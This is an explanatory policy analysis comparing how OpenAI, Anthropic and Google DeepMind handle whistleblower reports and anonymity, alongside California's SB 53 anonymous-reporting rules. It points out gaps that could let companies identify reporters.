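The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, campaigns for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public one among leading developers. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published theirs by then. Anthropic had published part of its policy, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes.

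| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid trying to identify a reporter? | Silent | No ban in AIWI's description | Not public | Silent |
| Who can make an exception? | Silent | Nobody named in AIWI's description | Not public | Silent |
| Does a ban bind the security team? | Silent | No ban in AIWI's description | Not public | Silent |
| What happens if a report names an executive? | Check for conflicts of interest, but no separate route | Reports about the officer who receives them go to the president | Investigators can act independently, according to the company | The accused officer or director does not get the quarterly copy |

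### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI tells staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that if they report anonymously through its Integrity Line, it has "no way to access the metadata" to work out who they are. That metadata would include details such as the sender's internet address. Investigators send any questions through the line, and the reporter can choose whether to answer.

But the promise covers only the Integrity Line. It does not stop anyone from checking the company's network for laptops that connected to the line, asking colleagues who they think filed the report, or pasting the report into a tool that searches Slack and email. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used any of these methods to identify a reporter, but its policy doesn't forbid them.

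A reporter might argue that a search is retaliation. OpenAI bans adverse action taken because of a report or to discourage others from making one. A threatening interview would probably qualify, but the argument is weaker for a search of access logs that the reporter never hears about.

OpenAI does not ban searches, so it has no procedure for exceptions. Its country-specific rules allow some identification. In Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, and it promises to do so only when necessary. AIWI points out that only the policy's EU appendix, which follows the directive, requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity. Elsewhere, OpenAI makes a general promise to share what staff report with a limited number of people who need to know.

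The weakest part of the policy is the security team's role. Staff can report misconduct to the team, which may also investigate it, and OpenAI counts leaks to the media as misconduct. Suppose an engineer tells the Integrity Line that a model failed a safety test, and a newspaper reports the failure a week later. The security team could be investigating both the complaint and the leak, and the complaint would be the best available clue to who leaked it. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but the policy doesn't require the two investigations to be kept separate.

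If a report names an executive, that same check should keep the executive from running the investigation. OpenAI may also notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. But the policy has no separate route for these reports. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager", which is awkward when the report concerns the chief executive.

Reports about AI safety follow a different process. The compliance team reviews them with experts and may pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. That may be a sensible way to settle a technical disagreement, but an employee who believes the chief executive wrongly overruled a safety test could be told only that the chief executive was the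 right person to decide.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Staff can report them anonymously through software from NAVEX. Anthropic has separate internal policies for other misconduct, which it had not made public when AIWI wrote in December 2025.

Reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A report about that officer goes to the president instead. Anthropic handles the problem of an accused recipient more clearly than OpenAI does, but the president is also a senior executive and may have taken part in the same decision. AIWI does not describe a route that avoids both of them, but it credits Anthropic as the first leading developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing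 its reporting system. Those reviews could cover attempts to identify people who file reports, as Barclays' reports to its regulators had to.

The best source on Google DeepMind is its own answers to the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The company cited Google's public code of conduct and said several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It said that staff can report anonymously, that technical measures protect their identity, and that investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

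These answers are of limited use, because developers chose them from a list and outsiders can't compare them with the internal policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave the same answer about independent investigations. The question on anonymity offered four choices, from no anonymous reporting to technical protections with promises of confidentiality. None dealt with attempts to identify the person who made a report, so a developer could give the best answer and still allow its security team to search for that person.

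OpenAI's answer to a question about outside disclosures also calls for caution. The question gave regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples, and OpenAI chose the option for full protection. It then added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. An employee who read only the first part might wrongly conclude that OpenAI would protect them if they went to a newspaper.

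### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

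The law doesn't explicitly bar a developer from looking for the person who used the channel, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which thinks companies will probably be able to identify internal reporters. A lawyer could still argue that a process isn't "reasonable", as the law requires, or truly anonymous if the company hunts for the people who use it.

Limiting who can use the channel may make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. The law guarantees access only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 60 are covered, identifying one person takes about 12.3 bits of information when anyone on staff could be the reporter, but about 5.9 when only covered employees could be. A developer that keeps everyone else out of the channel therefore has more than half the information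 it needs to identify the reporter before it reads the report.

Opening the channel to all staff would remove this problem. OpenAI's policy appears to do this, since it doesn't restrict who may report anonymously about AI safety. AIWI praised the policy for giving more people access. Having more possible reporters also makes it harder to identify safety staff who use the channel.

The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done. These updates can help the reporter decide whether to go to the attorney general next. But a reporter who checks for them on a work laptop may leave a dozen entries a year in the company's network logs. OpenAI promises in its policy to give an update within 30 days and to tell the reporter when the matter is closed, but it doesn't promise monthly updates. AIWI notes that the company may provide them anyway.

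At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but it also means more people see the text and might recognize its author. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception is sensible but narrow. If an engineer writes that "someone skipped the final safety test" without knowing that an executive ordered it, the report names no officer, and the executive could receive a copy. Even when the exception applies, the law doesn't expressly forbid a colleague to tell the accused what the report contains.

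If the developer does identify the reporter, the law bans retaliation and makes it easier to prove. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether that conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking.

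Covered employees may use the channel to report in good faith, but this protection against retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an employee with good faith but not reasonable cause could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that part of the law. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior, aren't covered unless a court treats them as employees.

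The fines are also small for companies of this size. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections, which is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer. Breaking SB 53's other rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million. An employee who sues could also win damages.
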